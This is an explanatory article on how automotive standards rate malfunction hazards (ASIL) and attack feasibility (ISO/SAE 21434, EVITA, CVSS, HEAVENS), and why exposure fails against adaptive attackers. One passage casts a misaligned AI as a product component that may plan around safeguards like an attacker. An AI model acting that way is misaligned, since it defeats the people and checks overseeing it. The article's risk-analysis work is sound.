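# Attack feasibility ratings from automotive cybersecurity and their use for hazards from misaligned AI

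## What do car makers rate in a safety analysis and in a security analysis?

In automotive cybersecurity, attack feasibility is a rating of how easily someone could carry out a particular attack on a vehicle, on a four-step scale from very low to high. Engineers decide which threats need countermeasures by combining this rating with one for the damage the attack would do. The method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineering society SAE International.

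By 2021 car makers had already spent a decade rating the danger from electronics that malfunction without an attack. For example, a sensor reports a wrong value, a control unit loses power, or a line of code does something nobody intended. Functional safety is protection against harm from such malfunctions, and its standard for cars is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. The rating method is in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3*, whose current edition dates from December 2018 and is due for revision.

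A car that brakes hard for no reason is equally dangerous whether a chip failed or a hacker sent the command, but engineers rate the two cases with different parameters. Different engineers usually do the two ratings. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes separate teams for accidental failures and malicious attacks, whose conclusions can conflict. For example, strong encryption protects a message but also delays it.

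### Rating a malfunction

In ISO 26262, a malfunction is a failure, or any behaviour of a system that its designers did not intend. A hazard is a potential source of injury that a malfunction creates, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the car is doing at the time, such as driving on a motorway at 120 km/h or moving through a car park. The standard calls this the operational situation, and engineers rate the hazard and the situation together.

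NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published an analysis of this kind in 2018 for a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The analysts identified five hazards and assessed each one against 48 operational situations, which they drew up from four variables: speed, type of road, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present. Every assessment needs three classes.

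| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable: about 99% of drivers or more can cope |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability: under 1% of operating time | Normally controllable: 90% or more can cope |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability: 1% to 10% of operating time | Difficult to control or uncontrollable: fewer than 90% can cope |
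| 4 | (no such class) | High probability: over 10% of operating time | (no such class) |

Severity describes how badly people would be hurt. Car makers can rate it with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale from 0 to 6 that ISO 26262 includes for this purpose. For example, a hazard is rated S3 if it carries more than a 10% chance of an injury at level 5 or 6.

Exposure is easier to misread. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the standard's definition, which concerns being in a situation that is "hazardous if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". Engineers assume the malfunction happens and estimate how much of the time the car is in a situation where it would be dangerous, so the class doesn't include the likelihood of the fault itself. Developers must then make the fault rare, and the rating determines how hard they must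 work at it. A sister standard, ISO 21448, also uses the term for hazards that arise without a fault, as when a camera misreads a faded lane marking. It uses exposure alongside another factor, occurrence, which is the chance of meeting the conditions that trigger the misbehaviour.

Controllability is whether the driver, passengers or people outside the car can still avoid the harm by reacting in time after the malfunction. In practice, the rating is mostly about the driver.

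The percentages in the table are guide values, and engineers have a lot of room in applying them. The figures for E3 and C2 come from *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an article in Electronic Design by Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee, who worked on safety-certified software at QNX Software Systems. They add that neighbouring classes of exposure and of controllability differ by a factor of ten. Since one driver in ten fails to cope under C2, one in a hundred does under C1, which gives the 99% in the table. The standard does not specify the sample of drivers behind the 90% for C2, and it describes those drivers as "usually" avoiding harm. Exposure also depends on place. Black ice on a bridge, for example, is rare in Florida but routine in Manitoba.

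Fixed rules are a poor substitute for this judgement. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that assist with safety analysis, includes a simple rule-based rater for comparison. The rater assigns E4 to city streets and highways and E3 to parking, then lowers the rating by one class in bad weather or poor visibility because the combination is rarer. Its final safety levels scored 0.171, where 1 means full agreement with the benchmark's reference answers. The best language model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261.

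### From three classes to one level

That final level is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. It runs from A to D, and it sets how rigorous the development of the system must be. Below A lies "QM", for quality management, which means that a company's ordinary quality processes are enough. ISO 26262 gives the combinations in a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reduces the table to a sum. Add the three class numbers:

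- 10 gives ASIL D
- 9 gives ASIL C
- 8 gives ASIL B
- 7 gives ASIL A
- 6 or less gives no ASIL, and neither does any combination with a zero in it

Adding the class numbers makes sense because the classes for exposure and controllability go up in powers of ten. Adding their numbers is roughly equivalent to multiplying the probability that the car is in the dangerous situation by the probability that the driver then fails to cope. Severity has no such scale, and its class number just shifts the total.

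*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that deploys unprompted under ASIL D, failure of the brake lights under ASIL B, and failure of the rear lights on both sides under ASIL A.

In one of NHTSA's cases, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway. The lane-centring system steers too little, the driver is not paying attention, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid object. People may die, so severity is S3. Highway driving at this speed takes up more than a tenth of operating time, so exposure is E4. The inattentive driver will not recover the car, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

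Suppose instead that the fault could do harm only in a rare situation, one that accounts for less than 1% of driving. The crash would be just as deadly and the driver just as unable to prevent it, so severity stays at S3 and controllability at C3. Exposure falls to E2, which lowers the sum to 8 and the rating to ASIL B. The required development rigour drops by two levels only because the dangerous situation is rare. NHTSA's analysts note that a hazard of the highest severity can be rated ASIL A or even QM if exposure is low enough or control easy enough. As a safeguard, a hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation, so a rare situation lowers the requirement only if no common one is as bad.

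Controllability can change the result just as much. The analysts rated the same hazard, too little steering, ASIL B for cars whose drivers stay engaged and ASIL D for cars whose drivers do not. They found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for fully self-driving vehicles, and they assumed C3 throughout because some designs have no steering wheel. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes keeping the C class but supporting it with evidence from fault-injection tests and from observers, so that a reviewer can trace how the class was chosen.

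### Rating an attack

The security analysis is called a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, shows the steps in a small example for an electric car window.

Engineers start with the assets, meaning anything of value that an attack could compromise, including control units, sensors, software and the messages between them. One asset in the window system is the force sensor. If the closing window meets more than 100 newtons of resistance, for instance from a hand, the sensor's signal makes the window go down again. Each asset has properties worth protecting, chiefly confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it is there when needed). The loss of such a property leads to a damage scenario, an adverse consequence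 for a road user. In this example, the window keeps closing on the hand. The threat scenario is the potential cause of the damage, here an attacker switching off the function that reads the sensor.

Engineers then give each damage scenario an impact rating of negligible, moderate, major or severe for its effect on safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy. They must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262 (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*), so severity carries over from the older scheme largely unchanged. Costantino and colleagues rate the crushed hand as severe.

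A safety engineer would recognise most of the work up to this point, but the next step has no counterpart in ISO 26262. The analysts look for attack paths, which are sequences of deliberate actions that bring about the threat. They find that an attacker could send a malicious message through the car's network connection, or get into the car and plug a device into the diagnostic port. They rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low, based in this example on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that the attack needs. They rate the network path low and the diagnostic port path medium.

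Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Companies may use their own matrix or formula for this. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the example matrix from the standard:

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
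| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If several paths lead to the same threat, the easiest one determines the feasibility rating. The disabled force sensor therefore has a risk value of 4 on this matrix, from severe impact and medium feasibility. If the network were the only path, the risk value would be 3.

In the last step, treatment, the manufacturer can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with countermeasures, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. For the window, Costantino and colleagues suggest a security gateway between the diagnostic port and the control unit. They also criticize the standard for setting no thresholds for action, so two companies can find the same risk in the same part and treat it differently.

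The standard is voluntary, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a binding rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, requires manufacturers to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" for each type of vehicle. The authorities must refuse type approval, the official clearance that a new model needs, if the manufacturer has not done this assessment or has ignored any of the threats in the regulation's annex. Those threats range from forged messages and tampered software updates to staff who abuse their access. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. It prescribes no particular method, though a footnote gives ISO/SAE 21434 as an example of what the authorities' experts should know. When the authorities test a vehicle themselves, they concentrate on the risks that the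 manufacturer rated high. After approval, manufacturers must keep the assessment current and report on new attacks at least once a year.

### Coincidence and effort

Safety and security analyses both start with how severe the harm would be, but they differ in what makes a severe harm count for less. Abouelnaga and Jakobs use unintended full braking at high speed as their example of a damage scenario. A safety engineer asks how often a car is in traffic where a sudden stop would cause a collision, and whether the people involved could still avoid it, because in a safety analysis the harm depends on a fault coinciding with unrelated circumstances. A security engineer asks how hard it would be for someone who wants to cause the harm to forge the braking messages. That answer includes no frequency, and Unger and colleagues avoid the word "probability" for feasibility because nobody could compute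 it as a statistic.

The security question suits an adaptive adversary, an opponent who observes the defences and chooses the target, time and method accordingly. ISO/SAE 21434 covers only human opponents, since it defines an attacker as a "person, group, or organization". A misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, fits neither scheme neatly. It is part of the product, as a faulty control unit is, but if it is capable enough it may also plan around the safeguards as an attacker would. Few published works directly address whether engineers would judge the hazards from such a system better by the effort it would need to cause harm or by exposure and controllability.

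## How is an attack feasibility rating calculated?

Analysts usually rate the feasibility of an attack path by adding up points. They score the path on five factors (time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment), and the total determines whether its feasibility is high, medium, low or very low. Engineers call this the attack-potential approach. Attack potential means the effort that an attack requires, so a high attack potential corresponds to a low feasibility. As Breier and Hou explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), ISO/SAE 21434 lets each company choose its own method and offers three examples in Annex G. The attack-potential approach is the most detailed of the three.

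### The five factors

The point scale in Annex G closely resembles an earlier one from EVITA, an EU-funded research project in which BMW, Bosch, Continental and others worked on protecting the networks inside cars. Ruddle, Ward and colleagues defined the factors in the EVITA scale in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (2009).

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find a weakness, develop an attack and carry it out. Someone who repeats a known attack needs much less time. Ruddle and colleagues acknowledged this but gave a single score covering both discovery and repetition. Smart card evaluators score the first discovery and later repetitions separately, but Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not.

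Specialist expertise is general knowledge of the technology and of ways to attack it. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person knows how security behaves in the type of product being attacked, and an expert knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware. The top level, multiple experts, applies when different steps of the attack need experts from different fields. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient.

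Knowledge of the item means information about the particular system under attack. It may be public, restricted, confidential or strictly confidential. Restricted information includes documents that a company shares with partners under a non-disclosure agreement. Confidential information stays within certain teams at the developer, and strictly confidential information stays with a few individuals.

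The window of opportunity is the kind and duration of access to the target that an attack needs. EVITA's scheme rated access as easy if the attack needed at most a day with the target and at most ten targets. Access was moderate up to a month and 100 targets, and difficult beyond that. It was unlimited if the attacker could reach as many targets as necessary without risking detection. The factor is separate from elapsed time because an attacker may spend months preparing an attack that needs only a few minutes with the car.

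Standard equipment is readily available, while specialised equipment is equipment the attacker can get without undue effort. Bespoke equipment is made to order, restricted in its distribution or very expensive. The highest level is for attacks whose separate steps need different bespoke equipment.

These are the example values in Annex G:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
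|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0 | Up to 1 week: 1 | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 6 months: 17 | Over 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Multiple experts: 8 | |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 | Strictly confidential: 11 | |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 | |
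| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 7 | Multiple bespoke: 9 | |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The steps between levels are uneven. An attack that takes five weeks instead of four scores 13 more points for time alone, which is almost the full width of the "high" band. The largest entry in the table is 19, which still falls in the medium band, so a path can rate low or very low only if it has at least two obstacles. For example, an attack that takes more than six months but is otherwise within reach of a layman with public information, ordinary tools and unlimited access rates medium.

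Adding the scores also lets one factor compensate for another. Ruddle and colleagues noted that expertise or equipment can often replace time, so the same attack may be carried out slowly with little of either or quickly with more. If an attack took too long to be useful, or if the attacker could never get enough access, the EVITA team scored that factor as infinite and treated the path as not exploitable. The table in Annex G has no infinite score.

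All these points measure what the attack path requires. An attack that takes bespoke equipment gets 7 points, even if the analysts are worried about an intelligence service that already owns the equipment. Ruddle and colleagues treated the attacker's resources as a separate quantity, with an attack succeeding if those resources exceed what the system can withstand. Analysts can therefore rate a path without first deciding who the attacker is. The window of opportunity is a partial exception. An owner has unlimited access to the car and a thief does not, so the analysts have to decide whose access they are rating.

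### Three attacks, scored

Ruddle and colleagues scored several dozen attacks on the cars of their time, which had no special security measures. The table shows three of their estimates and the rating each gets under the later ISO/SAE 21434 bands.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS spoofing | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
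| Access to in-car interfaces | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 14 | Medium |
| Malicious code flashed to a controller | 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 41 | Very low |

GPS spoofing means sending false satellite signals so that the car miscalculates its position. The team estimated that a proficient person with specialised equipment would need up to a month. The other two factors add no points, since the necessary information is public and the attacker can send the signals without special access.

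The second attack exploits a weakness in one of the car's interfaces to feed in false data. It takes no more than a day, but it needs an expert with restricted information, some access to the car and specialised equipment. Its total of 14 is the lowest that counts as medium. If the analysts had judged the access unlimited instead of easy, the rating would have been high.

Flashing means overwriting the software on a control unit. Flashing malicious code takes an expert up to six months and requires confidential information, up to a month of access and bespoke equipment. This rating is much less sensitive to the details, because the path's score could fall by 16 points and the rating would still be very low.

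The EVITA and ISO/SAE 21434 scales differ in places. EVITA used five classes, with an extra boundary at 10 points, so it put GPS jamming (4 points) in an easier class than GPS spoofing. ISO/SAE 21434 would rate the feasibility of both as high. EVITA also had a level for attacks that take up to three months, worth 10 points. Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 lacks that level and gives such attacks 17 points. EVITA gave 21 points, including 10 for time, to an attack that takes full control of the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. A total of 21 would mean low feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434, but rescoring the time with Annex G raises the total to 28, which means very low feasibility.

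### From single steps to a risk value

Most attacks take several steps, and most goals can be reached in more than one way. EVITA handled this with attack trees, diagrams that break a goal down into the attacks that could achieve it. The team converted each total into a class from 5 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and then combined the classes. An attack that requires several steps gets the class of its hardest step, and a goal that can be reached in several ways gets the class of the easiest one.

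In one of the team's examples, an attacker wants to trigger a false emergency call from a car by faking a message about emergency braking. One method is to spoof the GPS position (class 4) and also send fake wireless messages (class 5). Both steps are necessary, so the combination gets the lower class, 4. Another method is to intercept and alter messages on the car's internal network, which the team put in class 2. Either method is enough, so the attacker's goal gets the higher of the two methods' classes, which is 4.

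The rule for necessary steps can make an attack look easier than it is, because it ignores the effort for every step but the hardest. The GPS spoofing takes up to a month and the fake messages up to a week. An attacker who prepares them one after the other may need more than a month, which scores 17 for time instead of 4. With a proficient attacker (3) and specialised equipment (4), the path scores 24 points. That is low feasibility on the ISO/SAE 21434 bands, although each step scored separately has high feasibility. Breier and Hou avoid this by scoring each factor for the complete path. The levels for multiple experts and multiple bespoke equipment also make sense only for a whole path, since they apply when different steps need different expertise or equipment.

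When an attacker has a choice of paths, the example in ISO/SAE 21434 rates the attack by the easiest one, as EVITA does, so blocking that path lowers the rating only to that of the next easiest. Breier and Hou describe a gateway, the computer that passes messages between a car's networks, which contains a secret code shared by all cars of the same model. An attacker can read the code through a debug port that the developers left open, and this path scores 3 points. If the port is locked, the attacker can still disturb the chip's power supply so that the chip skips a security check, or work out the code from the chip's power consumption. Breier and Hou score each of these harder methods at 8 points, which still means high feasibility, because nobody has tested whether the chip resists them. Their remedy is to redesign the system so that the gateway no longer holds a shared code.

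The standard's example risk matrix then combines the threat's feasibility with its impact to give a risk value. EVITA's attack tree for unauthorised braking includes both the attack that sends bogus data through an in-car interface (rated medium) and the one that flashes malicious code to a controller (rated very low). Suppose these are the only two attack paths in a car and the impact is severe. The easier path determines the threat's feasibility, so feasibility is medium and the risk value is 4. If engineers secure the interface so well that only the flashing attack remains, the value drops to 2, the lowest this matrix gives for a severe impact.

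### Two simpler methods

The second example in Annex G borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams in many industries use to score software flaws. It takes the part of the score that describes how easy a flaw is to exploit:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, or how close the attacker must get. C is the complexity of the attack, P is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U is user interaction, or whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Each has a fixed set of weights, and a larger weight means an easier attack. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the weights run from 0.44 to 0.77 for complexity, from 0.27 to 0.85 for privileges and from 0.62 to 0.85 for user interaction.

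Breier and Hou calculate E for a typical attack on a chip, which needs physical access (V = 0.20) and is complex (C = 0.44), but needs no privileges and no help from a user (0.85 each). The result is 0.52, which counts as very low, as does any value up to 1.05. With the highest weights for everything else, an attack that needs physical access reaches only 0.91, while an attack over a network can reach 3.89. Because the weights are multiplied, one small weight keeps the whole product low, whereas four easy factors can outweigh one large obstacle in the points method.

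The third method uses the attack vector alone:

- network (from anywhere, for instance over the internet): high
- adjacent (from nearby, such as within radio range): medium
- local (from within the system itself): low
- physical (by touching the hardware): very low

Such a rating takes seconds and needs no estimates of time or skill. HEAVENS 2.0, a risk method for cars, offers a similar shortcut based on how close the attacker must get. Abouelnaga and Jakobs consider it an oversimplification, but one that lets analysts dismiss minor threats with little work. The choice of method can reverse the ranking of two attack paths. In the earlier example of the car window, the network path rated low and the diagnostic port path medium under the five factors. By attack vector alone, the network path would rate high and the port path very low.

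### Where the factors came from

The five factors predate automotive cybersecurity and come from ISO/IEC 18045, the handbook for evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. ISO/IEC (2026) recently issued a new edition of the handbook. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, gives smart cards, digital tachographs and smart meters as examples of products evaluated under the scheme. An evaluator uses attack potential to judge whether a finished product would withstand an attacker of a given strength.

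The EVITA team needed a likelihood to measure risk. They cautiously assumed that someone will carry out any attack that is possible and brings even a small benefit. They then reasoned that more people can manage an easy attack than a hard one, so the easy attack is more likely to succeed. They therefore turned the point totals into classes of "attack probability". The team did not count potential attackers, so the step from effort to likelihood is an assumption. ISO/SAE 21434 rates feasibility instead and doesn't require a probability. EVITA also kept a class for the driver's ability to avoid an accident, which the standard's risk calculation leaves out.

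Lautenbach (2025), in *Automotive Cybersecurity*, describes a risk method that members of HEAVENS, a Swedish research project, published in 2016. The method drew on the Common Criteria and followed the workflow of ISO 26262, so that car makers could adopt it without much disruption. It produced a "security level" as a counterpart to the ASIL. Also in 2016, SAE included the method among the examples in J3061, the first international standard for automotive cybersecurity. Through J3061, it influenced ISO/SAE 21434, which replaced J3061 in 2021. Lautenbach and two colleagues then revised HEAVENS, making twelve changes to comply with the new standard and five to fix other weaknesses. They called the result HEAVENS 2.0.

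HEAVENS 2.0 has no factor for elapsed time. Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that its developers considered time a by-product of the other four factors. An attack that needs experts, secret information and special equipment will usually take long. The method scores each of the four factors from 0 (hardest) to 3 (easiest) and divides the sum by the maximum of 12. Leaving out time makes a difference for slow attacks. Flashing malicious code to a controller, for example, scores 1 on each factor, which gives 4 out of 12, or 0.33. HEAVENS rates this low, because very low ends at 0.30. The points method in Annex G rates the same attack very low only because its six months of work add 17 points. The other 24 points alone would give a rating of low.

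HEAVENS 2.0 also splits the window of opportunity into two parts. Analysts first rate the means of access, from taking the car apart with electronic tools to connecting over the internet. Then they rate how much of the time the target is open to attack, from rarely to always. A matrix combines the two ratings.

### Setting a target

A feasibility rating describes an attack path as it currently is. A car maker that orders a component also needs to tell the supplier how hard the component should be to attack. The working group behind ISO/SAE 21434 has developed targeted attack feasibility (TAF) for this purpose in a supplementary document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes TAF as the feasibility rating that a path should have after engineers apply security controls.

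Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* gives an example from the project group she co-chairs. A car maker is developing a system in which a secure gateway protects a component ordered from a supplier. The car maker specifies "TAF 1" for the component's communication pathway, which means the supplier's measures must reduce the feasibility of the attack path to medium. The car maker doesn't have to reveal the design of the whole system, and the supplier can choose the measures.

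With the points method, controls meet a target of this kind by adding enough points. The in-car interface has 14 points and a low rating starts at 20, so if the target is low, the controls must add at least 6. Stronger authentication could raise the time for an attack from a day to a month, which adds 4 points, and force the attacker to spend weeks with the car, which adds 3. The new total of 21 meets the target if the controls are as strong as the supplier thinks.

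PAS 8475 addresses that concern with a second concept, cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs). A CAL sets how thorough the development work must be, as an ASIL does in functional safety, while TAF sets how strong the protection should be. Car makers derive a CAL from the impact and the attack vector instead of the full risk value because, according to Lightman, a CAL should rest on stable factors and risk can change over time.

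The TAF part is an informative annex, so companies can comply with the document without using it. Wooderson expected the document to be published in the first quarter of 2026, but it has been delayed. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists the July 2026 edition as a draft, and Breier and Hou describe the document as "under publication".

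## Does exposure still mean anything when the adversary adapts?

Exposure lowers a safety rating because a random fault occurs regardless of what the car is doing. Suppose a sudden loss of power steering is deadly in only one situation, which takes up 1% of driving time. The fault is equally likely in any minute of driving, so only about one fault in a hundred coincides with the danger. An attacker who can cause the same loss of steering can wait for that situation and make every attack coincide with it.

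Multiplying the chance of a fault by the share of time spent in a dangerous situation is correct only if the two are independent. They are roughly independent when a chip wears out, but not when an attacker chooses the moment of the fault. In the earlier ISO 26262 example, a deadly and uncontrollable hazard dropped from ASIL D to ASIL B because the situation was rare, and nothing justifies that reduction if an attacker can wait for the situation to occur. Engineers could keep exposure and give every hazard the highest exposure class, but a factor with the same value everywhere can't help rank hazards, so they might as well drop it.

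An attacker doesn't need perfect timing. If a car is in the dangerous situation 1% of the time, a single malicious command sent without knowing what the car is doing has a 1% chance of hitting that situation, the same as a random fault. Repeating the command at 100 unrelated moments raises the chance of at least one hit to 63%, and 300 moments raise it to 95%. Malicious code that checks the car's speed before it acts needs only one attempt. An attacker who can reach a million cars at once doesn't have to wait, since about 10,000 of them are in the dangerous situation at any moment. Ruddle and colleagues accounted for attacks on many cars by adding a top severity class for life-threatening or fatal injuries in multiple vehicles.

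Exposure still matters partly because it affects how long the attacker must wait. If the dangerous situation comes up every day, the wait is short. If it comes up once a winter, the attacker may have to keep access to the car for months without anyone noticing, which makes the window of opportunity "difficult" and adds 10 points to the attack potential. Exposure also keeps its ordinary meaning for attackers who cannot choose their moment. For example, a radio jammer left running beside a road affects passing cars in whatever situation they are in.

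In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) make a similar point about patience, using an attacker who strikes only on a day when the chance of success is at least p. Suppose each day's chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5, the attacker waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. If p is 0.9, the average wait is ten days and the success rate is 95%. The target is the same in both cases, so nobody can predict how often attacks on it will succeed without knowing how patient the attacker is.

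### Assuming that someone will try

Besides timing, analysts need to know whether anyone will attack at all. The EVITA team cautiously assumed that someone will attempt any attack that offers even a small benefit, which sets the probability of an attempt to one. The only remaining uncertainty is whether anyone has enough resources to succeed, which is why a scale of effort could replace a probability.

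The team did use motive at an earlier stage. They listed eight kinds, from gaining a reputation as a hacker to mass terrorism, to help them think up attacks, but motive did not affect how those attacks were ranked. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, a shorter paper from the same project by Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues, notes that more motivated attackers may be willing to make more effort, but gives no score for motivation.

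One of their examples is a fake message that makes a car brake by reporting that a nearby vehicle has braked hard. They rate the safety severity 2, the attack probability 4 and the driver's ability to cope 2, which gives a risk level of 4 on a scale from 0 to "7+". The calculation leaves out how often another car is following closely enough to crash into the braking car.

### When attackers change their route

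Car makers have some records of past attacks, and it is tempting to use them as a substitute for exposure. An invented example shows the danger. Attackers can reach a car's brakes by two paths. In the past they used path A 90% of the time, with a success chance of 0.8, and path B 10% of the time, with a success chance of 0.6. Overall, 78% of attacks succeeded. The manufacturer now hardens path A, which lowers its success chance to 0.1. If attackers keep to their habits, the new success rate is:

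0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

If the attackers all switch to path B, it is 0.6. The manufacturer has then prevented less than a quarter of successful attacks, instead of the roughly four-fifths it expected.

Complete switching is the pessimistic limit. If only half of the attackers who used path A move to path B, the success rate is 0.375, which is two and a half times the forecast. The forecast also understates the value of hardening path B to 0.1 as well. If attackers keep to their usual paths, this seems hardly worth the money, because it lowers the success rate only from 0.15 to 0.10. If all the attackers who used path A switch, it lowers the rate from 0.6 to 0.1.

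Engineers who rate a threat by its easiest path, as in EVITA and the ISO/SAE 21434 example, avoid this mistake. They would have rated the car by path A before the hardening and by path B afterwards, without needing to know how often attackers had used either.

The success rates in the records can mislead too. Brown and Cox constructed a set of figures in which elite attackers had mostly chosen one type of attack and ordinary attackers the other:

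| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both groups, attack B is about twice as likely to succeed as attack A. Attack A has four times the success rate in the bottom row only because the elite attackers preferred it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that attack A is more likely to succeed and will spend the budget on stopping it. If the new defences push the elite attackers towards attack B, their success rate will almost double.

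### The dispute over terrorism risk

The most thorough argument about this question took place outside the car industry. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which targets to protect. Several methods in use multiplied three numbers: threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the loss if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such methods can fail to direct money where it reduces risk most.

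One objection is that the formula leaves out dependencies between the three numbers. If a site is unguarded on half of all days and an attacker strikes on half of all days, multiplying the averages gives a successful attack on a quarter of days. But if the attacker picks the unguarded days, the true figure is half. Exposure fails against an attacker for the same reason, because the attacker can choose when to act.

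Cox proposed a two-level model instead. In this model, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks a defence with those responses in mind.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a large assessment of bioterrorism that covered 28 biological agents. Experts supplied probabilities for each step of an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and acquiring it. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, came from the study of nuclear reactor accidents. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), an expert committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment and found faults ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way the DHS modelled terrorists. The DHS had treated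 terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the DHS had corrected it.

Five committee members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), explained the objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* with the example of 11 September. They wrote that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk seem insignificant. For instance, if an attack depends on five choices, each with a probability of one in ten, its probability is 1 in 100,000. If the attack would kill 3,000 people, the expected toll is 0.03 deaths.

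The mistake here is choosing probabilities without regard to the damage, which puts too much weight on attacks that would achieve little and too little on the ones terrorists would prefer. The multiplication isn't really at fault. Any attack described in enough detail is improbable, but an analyst who adds up all the possible attacks still gets the total risk.

The committee proposed three replacements:

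- a decision tree in which the terrorist always takes the branch with the greatest expected damage
- a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place
- a model from game theory

All of these models calculate the attacker's actions, whereas the DHS had asked experts to supply them as inputs. The National Research Council acknowledged that the three-stage model is very conservative, because it prepares the defender for the worst possible attack. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts.

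Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. Their argument has some merit, because people often assign probabilities to other people's decisions, and a government dividing a budget between floods and bombs needs some way to compare them.

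Brown and Cox replied that an attacker, unlike a flood, can read the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. Only the middle attack could then happen. Another attacker might attempt whatever the experts considered most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then have predicted the attack equally well, because the attacker would have followed that ranking too.

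Keeping the analysis secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In another of their examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. The defender can reduce the toll of one plan to 100,000 or of both to 200,000. Since plan B looks better for the attacker, a defender following a conventional analysis would concentrate on it.

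Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to plan A. Concentrating defenses on plan B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting against both plans saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn nothing useful beforehand, concentrating on plan B is the right choice.

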